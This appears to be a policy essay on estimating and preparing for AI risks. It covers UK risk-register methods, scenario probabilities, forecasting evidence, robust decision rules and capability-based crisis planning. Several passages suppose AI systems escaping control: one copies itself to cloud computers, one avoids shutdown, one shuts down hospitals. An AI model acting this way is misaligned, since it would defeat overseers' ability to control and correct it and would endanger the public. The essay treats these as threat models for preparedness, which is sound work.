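Other attackers could cause the same blackout. Say there is a 6% chance that a hostile state does it with its own AI, a 5% chance that an employee lets attackers in, and a 4% chance that attackers get in through a supplier. With the route in the story, that makes four. If no two of them can happen together, the ministry can add their probabilities, and the chance of the blackout is about 28%. If the routes are independent, it is about 25%. Either way, the blackout is roughly twice as likely as the story.

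An official who is reassured by the 13% figure has confused the chance of this particular story with the chance of a blackout. A reader can just as easily make the opposite mistake: because each step is more likely than not, the story may seem convincing even though it will probably never happen.

Some details make a story less likely without making the harm less likely. If the two 70% details had been the gang's nationality and the season of the attack, the blackout could have happened without them. The criminals' route would have kept its 26% chance, and the total would have been 41%. An analyst therefore has to check, for each detail, whether the harm depends on it.

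The result also depends heavily on the estimate for each step.

| Chance of each of the six steps | Whole story | Blackout by any of the four routes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 21% |
| 80% | 13% | 28% |
| 90% | 26% | 41% |

Few experts could say whether the theft of an AI model is 70% or 90% likely. But if a scenario depends on six steps, giving each step a 90% chance instead of 70% makes the whole scenario more than four times as likely.

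Arithmetic does set some limits: a harm is at least as likely as any one story that ends in it, and if every route to the harm passes through the same step, the harm can't be more likely than that step. Evidence about such a step is especially valuable, but the step has to be on every route. Proof that AI could never find flaws in grid software would rule out the gang's attack, but not the route in which an employee gives away a password.

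### Good evidence for every step

Research may support every step in a scenario without showing how likely the whole scenario is, because the steps affect one another. A security researcher may estimate the chance that someone steals a model, and an engineer may estimate the chance that an attack gets past the grid's defences. The engineer's estimate is probably based on today's defences. If the theft became public, grid operators might strengthen those defences, which would make the attack less likely to succeed than the engineer estimated.

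Suppose six researchers each study a different step of a scenario on its own, and each estimates an 80% chance that the step happens. The chance that all six happen could then be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It would be 80% if one cause, such as very fast AI progress, determined whether all the steps happened or none did. It would be zero if success at some steps always provoked a response that blocked another. Multiplying the six estimates gives 26%, but this assumes that the steps are independent, and steps in an AI scenario rarely are.

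Scenarios also leave out the chance that harm will come by a route nobody has written down. In evidence to a House of Lords committee, Simon Harwood described the UK's National Risk Register as "a list of things that we are comfortable with". Research also tends to focus on familiar dangers, so a well-sourced set of scenarios can have the same gap.

The ministry could check for missing routes by asking a separate group of forecasters for the chance of a long blackout from any attack, without showing them the four routes. If they said 35%, the seven points above the ministry's 28% would be a rough allowance for routes missing from the list. If they said 15%, at least one of the two estimates would be wrong. The ministry's figure might be too high, since Tetlock's experts on Canada gave too much probability to each future they had imagined in detail.

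### The UK's risk register

The British government assigns probabilities to many dangers. Its internal National Security Risk Assessment ranks them by likelihood and impact, and the National Risk Register is the public version. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July 2026.

For each risk in the UK government's National Risk Register, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in a set period and give it a score.

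| Score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

On this scale, the invented gang story would score 4 and the invented blackout 5. (In the real register, a national power outage is a low-likelihood risk.) Each percentage is the likelihood of a particular scenario, so it depends partly on how much detail the department wrote into that scenario.

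Officials know about this problem. In older guidance, published as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they asked departments for generic scenarios that could represent a type of risk, and said a description could be too specific to assess. They also told departments to score only single events, but to list other risks that might share a cause or make the damage worse. The 2026 register has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

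Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this system excludes the kind of risk that advanced AI poses, because it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. Both limits appear in the older guidance, but both are more complicated than this. The two-year limit now applies only to malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks. For non-malicious risks, such as storms and accidents, officials look five years ahead.

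A department could include an attack even if it was less likely than the floor of 1 in 100,000, provided there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. The guidance misprints 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, when it is 0.001%. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), a later public account of the method, doesn't mention a floor, so the floor may no longer apply.

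Such a low minimum probability would hardly exclude AI. An estimated 0.1% chance of an AI disaster next year would be 100 times the minimum. A larger obstacle is that officials needed evidence of a risk's probability under the guidance, and could set the risk aside for later review if there was too little evidence to assess it. They could therefore exclude a risk that might be large because nobody knew its size.

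An AI system that escaped human control would also be hard to classify. Officials score malicious risks by the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. An escaped system might behave much like an attacker even if no person intended harm. The classification could change the score, because officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. A danger with a constant 1.5% yearly chance has a 3.0% chance of occurring within two years and a 7.3% chance within five, so it would score 3 if officials called it malicious and 4 if they did not.

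### Where is AI in the register?

The UK government mostly avoids the question of how likely AI risks are by treating AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 such risks and explains that assessments based on probability work less well for risks that are long-lasting and affect whole systems. The entry on AI covers lost jobs, biased decisions, disinformation and help with designing bioweapons, and gives no likelihood for any of them.

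That approach suits the gradual loss of office jobs, which has no single date, but it suits a runaway AI system less well. If such a system began shutting down hospitals on a particular day, that would fit the government's own definition of an acute risk, which is a discrete event that needs a sudden emergency response.

In February 2026 an MP or peer asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* without saying yes or no. He pointed to the chronic risk assessment and to the science and technology department's separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control. He didn't say whether that register gives likelihoods.

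AI affects the public scores indirectly, because departments have to show how chronic risks such as AI make acute ones worse. The 2026 register has new entries for cyberattacks, including an attack on a water company with a 5–25% likelihood and a "moderate" impact of up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The magazine labels that likelihood "highly unlikely", while the government's guide calls the same 5–25% band "high" when it discusses pandemics. A minister who saw only these labels could think the two likelihoods were very different.

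The lack of a probability estimate hasn't stopped the British government from preparing. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government announced in October 2026 that it was getting ready for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems.

### The wrong pandemic

A high place in the register doesn't guarantee good preparation either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the list from 2008 to 2020. Yet Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, and people without symptoms could spread it.

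NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, lists the flaws that the inquiry found in the government's assessment of risk. Officials relied too much on the single influenza scenario. They planned more for dealing with a disease's effects than for preventing its spread, and didn't properly consider how one failure could set off others. They also gave too little thought to long-term risks and vulnerable people, and didn't connect the assessment closely enough to the plans.

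Officials judged correctly that a pandemic was one of the most serious dangers facing the country, so none of these flaws is an error about probability. They had planned in detail for a pandemic that unfolded differently from the one that came, and a more exact percentage would not have led them to prepare for spread without symptoms.

The scenario was only part of the problem. Hallett also found that health and social care were already running at close to or beyond capacity, and that high rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity made the population more vulnerable.

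The inquiry, which reported in July 2024, recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases. The Cabinet Office had already made the pandemic scenario more generic in the 2023 register. The 2026 register covers "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact.

A generic scenario covers more of the ways a harm could happen, so its probability is closer to that of the harm. But it gives planners less to rehearse. A hospital manager needs to know whether the disease spreads through the air and whether children are most at risk, and a "disease X" scenario specifies neither. Several specific scenarios under one general heading would provide those details, and officials could assign the probability to the heading.

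### The argument over climate scenarios

The Government Office for Science declines to give likelihoods for its five AI worlds because it considers the uncertainty too deep. It also expects the real future to combine parts of several worlds, or to begin in one and move to another.

Climate scientists had a similar dispute in 2001, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a set of emissions scenarios without probabilities. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that society first had to assess how likely the warming was. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, disagreed, arguing that researchers should study all potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely.

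Both sides had a good argument. An engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall needs some idea of the odds, and will make up a figure if climate scientists don't provide one. But future emissions depend on laws and investments that people have yet to choose, so their probability can't be calculated from past frequencies. It is also hard to assign probabilities to AI scenarios, which depend on both what the technology can do and what companies and governments decide.

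Climate researchers have estimated how likely a risk is under a given scenario without estimating how likely the scenario itself is. *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways* (Schneider and Mastrandrea, 2005) took possible emissions pathways as given and estimated how likely each was to lead to dangerous warming. A government could use such estimates to compare policies without anyone predicting which policy it would choose. The method relies on measurements of how temperature responds to greenhouse gases. AI researchers have no comparable measurements of how the risk of losing control of AI responds to, say, a doubling of computing power.

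A later dispute showed how readers can misjudge the likelihood of a scenario that has no stated probability. RCP8.5 is a pathway with very high emissions, which climate researchers adopted around 2011 as the top of a range. Many of them then called it "business as usual", and readers took it for the expected future. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that it assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which had become increasingly implausible. Others defended it because total emissions had stayed close to it so far, and because an extreme case is useful for testing. Both sides could accept it as a stress test. The label caused the damage by implying that the scenario was likely, though its developers had assigned it no probability.

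The British AI scenarios could also come to be treated as forecasts. The Government Office for Science wants departments to use them as a "shared baseline". That is safe while officials consider all five, but a department that planned around Transformation Economy alone might soon treat it as the forecast.

Politicians and advisers have also questioned whether governments can estimate such probabilities. Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment 'flawed'* reports that the House of Commons Defence Committee criticised the government for ranking threats as if it could reliably predict which ones would occur. According to the National Academies, the Institute of Medicine suggested in 2013 that US regulators use scenarios for events whose likelihood or impact is almost unknown.

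### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Evidence can partly settle whether long-range probabilities deserve any trust, but few researchers have waited long enough to collect it. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997. The forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change.

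The researchers picked topics where change was slow but not negligible. Over 25 years, the answer was yes to 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions. The table gives the average Brier scores over all three periods. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Topic | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
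| Changed borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons but none on borders. On both topics, they also beat a formula that gave every country the true overall rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time. Accuracy declined over longer periods, and the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

These results count against the claim that forecasting beyond a few years is always hopeless, but they come from a very small study. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear experts, and 34 in 1997. They answered quickly. The results also depend on how history happened to turn out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the experts' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

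Another weakness, which matters more for a risk register, is that forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers told them to answer zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of the answers were zero. Someone who put a risk at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 4%, so the study can't show whether experts can tell small risks apart, as officials must when they distinguish 0.1% from 0.5% for the British register.

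AI is harder to forecast than these topics because nobody has yet built a superintelligence, whereas forecasters in 1988 could look back on four decades of countries building nuclear weapons or deciding against it. But some parts of an AI scenario may be more predictable than others. Advanced AI needs chips and power stations, which outsiders can count, just as they can count the rare materials and large facilities that a nuclear programme needs. How Washington and Beijing will respond to each other is more like the question of borders. A planner might therefore trust an expert's probability for the growth of computing power more than the same expert's probability for a treaty.

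### Joining scenarios to forecasts

A minister with a perfectly accurate probability might still not know what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20% forecast gives little information about whether a particular action would change that probability. They recommend conditional questions about how likely an event is if the government acts and how likely it is if it doesn't, and they suggest using scenarios to find the questions worth asking.

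In the blackout example, planners can use the story to identify which step to change, but they need forecasters or engineers to supply the numbers. Suppose the ministry could cut the chance that the backup fails from 70% to 20% by requiring grid operators to keep manual controls. The chance of the gang's story happening would fall from about 13% to 4%. If the controls didn't affect the other three routes to a long blackout, the overall chance of one would fall from 28% to 19%. The ministry could then compare the cost of the controls with the value of a nine-point reduction.

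Scoblic and Tetlock propose another combination, in which planners write several scenarios for the distant future and identify the early signs each would produce. Forecasters then estimate how likely those signs are, and their estimates can be scored within months or a few years. As the results come in, planners learn which scenario the world is moving towards.

For example, a labour ministry might want to know whether the economy is heading for Transformation Economy or Augmented Growth. Suppose it considers only those two scenarios and starts by giving the first a 20% chance. Its forecasters think vacancies for junior office jobs have a 60% chance of falling by a fifth before 2028 if Transformation Economy is on the way, and a 20% chance if Augmented Growth is. If vacancies fall by that much, the ministry should raise its estimate for Transformation Economy from 20% to about 43%. If they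 don't, it should lower the estimate to about 11%.

Scoring holds forecasters accountable for their job vacancy forecasts, but it doesn't test every part of the calculation. The starting figure of 20% is a judgement. Only one of the two worlds can happen, so nobody can observe how vacancies would have behaved in the other. A team could also forecast vacancies very well and still be wrong about what they imply for 2030.

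In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar approach on the most extreme AI risk, an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause one by 2100. The median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

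Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. They expected that learning the answer to one of their best questions would, on average, close the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. The sceptics could accept that an AI system had copied itself and still doubt the many later steps to catastrophe, while the worried group could take a reassuring result to mean that the danger was only delayed. A government that postponed its decisions until early signs settled the probability could easily still be waiting in 2030.

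## How can planners use scenarios without knowing the odds?

A government can act without first settling the odds by asking how each of its options would turn out in several different futures and choosing one that does tolerably well in most of them. For departments that want to use its five AI worlds this way, the Government Office for Science recommends backcasting, stress testing and adding shocks.

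### Three exercises

In backcasting, officials describe the future their department wants by 2030, then work backwards to find the steps that would have to come first. Suppose a labour ministry wants most firms to use AI as they do in Augmented Growth, to produce more with their existing staff. Employers would need proven ways of organising such work by about 2029, so trials would have to begin in 2027, and the ministry would need money for them in its next budget. Officials also separate the steps Britain controls, such as that budget, from those it can only influence, such as the prices American developers charge. They don't need a probability for any of this because the ministry has chosen the future it is planning for, but listing the steps doesn't show that this future can be reached.

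In a stress test, planners take a policy and work out how it would perform in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what officials would have to change. For example, a plan to use AI to shorten hospital waiting lists would face a different problem in each scenario. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare. In Open Frontier, cheap models are plentiful but cyberattacks outpace defences. In Transformation Economy, hospitals depend on systems from two American companies. Keeping enough trained staff to run a ward without AI would help in all three, so officials could reasonably start there.

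The shock exercise challenges the assumptions behind a plan. A policy that officials expect to work might fail, a trend might stop, or something unexpected might happen. For example, safety checks agreed between the government and AI companies might fail because nobody can test a general system in every possible use. One of the office's examples is a welcome shock, in which every country comes to support the same safety standards. This is worth rehearsing too, because a department that has always assumed deadlock may have no proposal ready when it ends.

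### Three policies, three winners

After a stress test, officials still have to choose a policy. A labour ministry, for example, might have one budget and three ways to spend it. Adoption grants would pay firms to use AI. Income insurance would pay displaced workers most of their old wage for a year. A standby scheme would offer smaller grants and put the insurance into law now, but the insurance would pay out only once heavy job losses began. The invented scores below rate, out of 10, how well each policy would protect and raise workers' incomes.

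| World | Adoption grants | Income insurance | Standby scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Open Frontier | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Augmented Growth | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Transformation Economy | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Take-Off | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| **Average** | **6.0** | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| **Worst score** | 1 | **4** | 3 |
| **Largest regret** | 6 | 6 | **4** |

Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same world. In Transformation Economy, grants score 2 and insurance scores 8, so a ministry that had chosen grants would have a regret of 6.

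Grants have the highest average because they do very well in the three worlds where most people keep their jobs. Insurance has the highest worst-case score. The standby scheme has the smallest maximum regret, since it is never more than four points behind the best choice. Each rule reflects a different attitude to risk, and ministers have to decide which one the country should take.

The rules also have known faults. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers the economic models used in climate policy, warns that choosing by the worst case is often too conservative. Here, the ministry would give up six points in Augmented Growth by doing so. Under least regret, removing one option can change how the others rank. If the ministry struck income insurance off the list, the largest regret would become 3 for grants and 4 for the standby scheme, so grants would win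 even though neither policy had changed.

### Asking for the odds last

Robust decision making is a method for finding plans that do reasonably well across many futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in 2003. Analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again. They ask only afterwards how likely those conditions would have to be for another plan to be better.

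The labour ministry can ask this about its table. Suppose it treats the two worlds with heavy job losses, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, as equally likely, and the other three as equally likely to one another. Grants then have the best average if the combined chance of the first two is below about 48%, and insurance has the best average if it is above. Officials therefore only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below that level. The standby scheme never has the best average, but it suits a ministry that cannot tell which is the case and wants to avoid a large mistake.

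*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across several competing models of the climate and economy without giving any model a probability. As its title indicates, a policy that has to work in all of them cuts emissions faster. AI policy planners have no comparable models, so running a thousand scenarios would mostly produce more guesses. Even in climate policy, according to *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025), analysts often study uncertainty but rarely use the results to design a policy.

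Planners can still look for robust options by hand. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes four futures in which the net effect of AI ranges from large benefit to large harm. He argues that the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents helps in all four and matters most in the worst. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI late but suffers 5% less damage from it eventually overtakes the country that got it first. This conclusion depends partly on how the futures were set up. They have similar benefits and differ in how much damage AI does, so anything that limits damage will help in each. A finance ministry would still want to know how much such measures cost.

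### What a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI crises. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in each crisis, instead of ranking crises by likelihood. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can work out today who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency shut the computers down.

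Planners who don't know the odds can still use scenarios for capability-based planning, as defence and homeland security departments already do for other threats. Mengesha and colleagues cover four classes of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three factors, each with two possible values, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The factors for cyberattacks are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether AI acts without human approval. For loss of control, they are how widespread the capability is, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself.

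The paper has four classes of eight scenarios, which makes 32, although it also gives totals of 28 and 29. The team tried to fill every combination so that a reader can see what the set covers, whereas the British office removed some combinations and then held a vote. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the most severe.

Each government capability pairs an action with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make the ability to cut off AI systems that are already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities and devised five questions to ask about each one in each scenario:

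| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| How much would it help? | Three levels |
| How much harm would using it do? | Three levels |

Rating 65 capabilities against 32 scenarios takes 2,080 sets of answers, before a second rater checks any of them. In the pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

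The early results suggest that governments would find it much harder to improvise in some crises than in others. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference seems plausible, because health agencies and cybersecurity centres already exist. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had built 11 could still fail.

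These figures are a five-person team's opinions about 13 capabilities. Where no state has tried something, such as recalling a model from thousands of computers, the team could only make an informed guess about whether it would work. The team also assumed a generally competent government, so the ratings don't show how prepared any particular country is.

### Does the choice of rule matter?

Mengesha and colleagues ranked the 13 capabilities by five different rules. Each rule counts the share of scenarios in which a capability passes a test:

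| Rule | What a capability must do to pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at only financial and operational cost |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, in scenarios that threaten human existence |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |

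Getting institutions to act and arranging joint international action came at or near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that, if fuller ratings confirm this, a government could start preparing before agreeing on the odds or on its attitude to risk. The decisive-only rule was the exception. Under it, getting institutions to act passed in only 4% of scenarios, and cutting off deployed AI systems led with 32%.

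The rules agree partly because they are similar. Four of them require a capability to help only partly, and all five count every scenario equally. Getting institutions to act will help a little in almost any emergency, so it scores well on all four. The order changed when a rule required a capability to help more. The labour ministry's three rules have less in common, and they led to three different policies.

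To see how much of the agreement comes from the rules themselves, an analyst could shuffle the ratings at random, apply the five rules and compare the resulting rankings. If the shuffled rankings agreed almost as well as the real ones, the pilot's result would be little evidence about AI crises. With more people, experts who don't know the rules could rate all 65 capabilities, and another team could write its own scenarios. The comparison should also include a rule that accounts for price, because none of the five would stop a government from spending its whole budget on the top-ranked capability.

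Some of the advice takes few enough resources that governments can follow it without waiting for these tests. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and to check which working relationships they already have with AI companies and allies. The back channel to Beijing that RAND's players wanted is a similar preparation. Britain could do this work through its National Capabilities Assessment, which tests 23 general response capabilities, though Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which further capabilities AI crises would require.

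### Equal weights are still weights

A planner who averages scores across scenarios without weighting them is in effect treating the scenarios as equally likely. The labour ministry did this, giving each world a 20% chance. If the office had split Take-Off into two versions with identical scores, the average for grants would fall to 5.2 and the average for insurance would rise to 5.3. Insurance would overtake grants, although nobody had learned anything new about the future. Insurance would also come out ahead if the ministry dropped all but the three worlds with more capable AI, as the health department did. It would then average 6.0, and grants 4.3.

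The US Department of Homeland Security based its list of target capabilities on 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. If planners simply counted scenarios, a capability that helped only against terrorists could be useful in up to 80% of them, while one that helped only in other disasters could be useful in at most 20%, however often those disasters struck. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the scenarios date from the mid-2000s and continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

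Mengesha and colleagues accept the objection and acknowledge that leaving out weights isn't neutral. They reply that weights would bring back the predictions they want to avoid, and that a bias readers can see is better than a hidden one. Their sampling does make the choices visible, but those choices still bias the results. Giving each class eight scenarios treats a biological attack and a seizure of power as equally important, and choosing the more severe scenario each time tilts the set towards catastrophe. The team found that its scenarios fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. Mass unemployment isn't one of the four classes, so the method could never lead planners to prepare for it.

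A stronger reply is to vary the weights and check whether the ranking changes. If a capability stays near the top whether cyberattacks count for a tenth of the total or half, officials don't need to settle how much they should count. If it drops from the top when they count for a third, officials know which disagreement to resolve. The worst-case and regret rules avoid double counting, because adding a copy of a scenario changes neither result. But adding a single new scenario can change both, so someone still has to decide which disasters are plausible enough to include.

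Sarma and colleagues also object that planners can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe, and that the downsides of excessive caution are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. They favour investments that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government experts who can test AI systems. Measures that are expensive and useful in only one kind of future are harder to defend, and for these a planner needs a way to delay the decision safely.

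### Two signposts in late 2026

A signpost is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that the world is moving towards one scenario or that a plan needs revising. The Government Office for Science asks departments what they would have to measure to know which of its scenarios was unfolding. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising plans that assume advanced AI is a long way off if AI systems complete multi-week software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research.

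The software trigger is close on METR's tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026, leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach two-week tasks by about March 2027. However, METR's headline figures usually assume 50% success, and its figures for 80% success were about three doublings lower in early 2026. If that gap has held, models would reach two-week tasks at 80% success in early 2028.

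The measurements are also rough. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for a model released in February 2026 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. At the current pace, models would take more than a year to get from 5 to 66 hours. METR reports in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

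AI seems further from doing work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents complete 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, but these tasks are much shorter than a multi-week project. A ministry that adopts this trigger should therefore specify the kind of project and the success rate now, so that its officials can agree in 2027 on whether AI has met it.

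It is harder to tell whether the research trigger has been met. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up steeply since February and about halfway to the threshold of half. Yet people still controlled research there and used AI largely as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an account of METR's November investigation. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. No public evidence shows that AI had automated half of the research at either company by late 2026, but Anthropic could plausibly reach that level within months.

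Outsiders might not find out when it does. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with internal data and concluded that the report understated how fast progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A ministry that relied on published reports would have reacted late. To use this signpost, a ministry needs either its own access to the companies or a law requiring them to report.

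Even when a threshold is visible, someone has to judge whether it has been crossed and what should follow. For example, Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that it looked as if the company had already crossed that threshold.

Sarma and colleagues expect this difficulty and advise against trip wires that set off a response automatically. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would use a trigger to start a reassessment, which is sensible when nobody can foresee the circumstances. But a reassessment can easily end with no decision. A government could guard against this by naming in advance who must meet, how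 soon, and which prepared options they must accept or reject in writing.

### How much warning is enough?

The right signpost depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to AI's demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but planners need to prepare the means of delivering it earlier, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation and administration.

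Research on current AI is especially useful for judging how early a signpost has to be. Suppose the labour ministry needs 24 months to pass its standby law and build the payment system, and begins when AI can manage one-week tasks. If the length of those tasks doubles every seven months, as it did on METR's older trend, AI will manage tasks of about 11 weeks by the time the scheme is ready. If it doubles every 3.6 months, AI will manage tasks of about 100 weeks by then. A signpost that gave enough warning at the old rate could come far too late at the new one. The ministry can work this out without knowing which of the five worlds it is heading for.

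Research can also establish what a response would require. An escape scenario is more useful if its author has found out how long a cloud company takes to identify and shut down a customer's machines, and whether any law could compel it to do so. The answers differ between countries. Mengesha and colleagues note that a government can cut off computing power more easily if the computers are on its own territory. In Transformation Economy, Britain relies increasingly on European cloud computing, so officials there could pass an emergency shutdown law, rehearse it and still find that many of the machines they needed to stop were abroad. They would have to negotiate agreements with other governments before the crisis.
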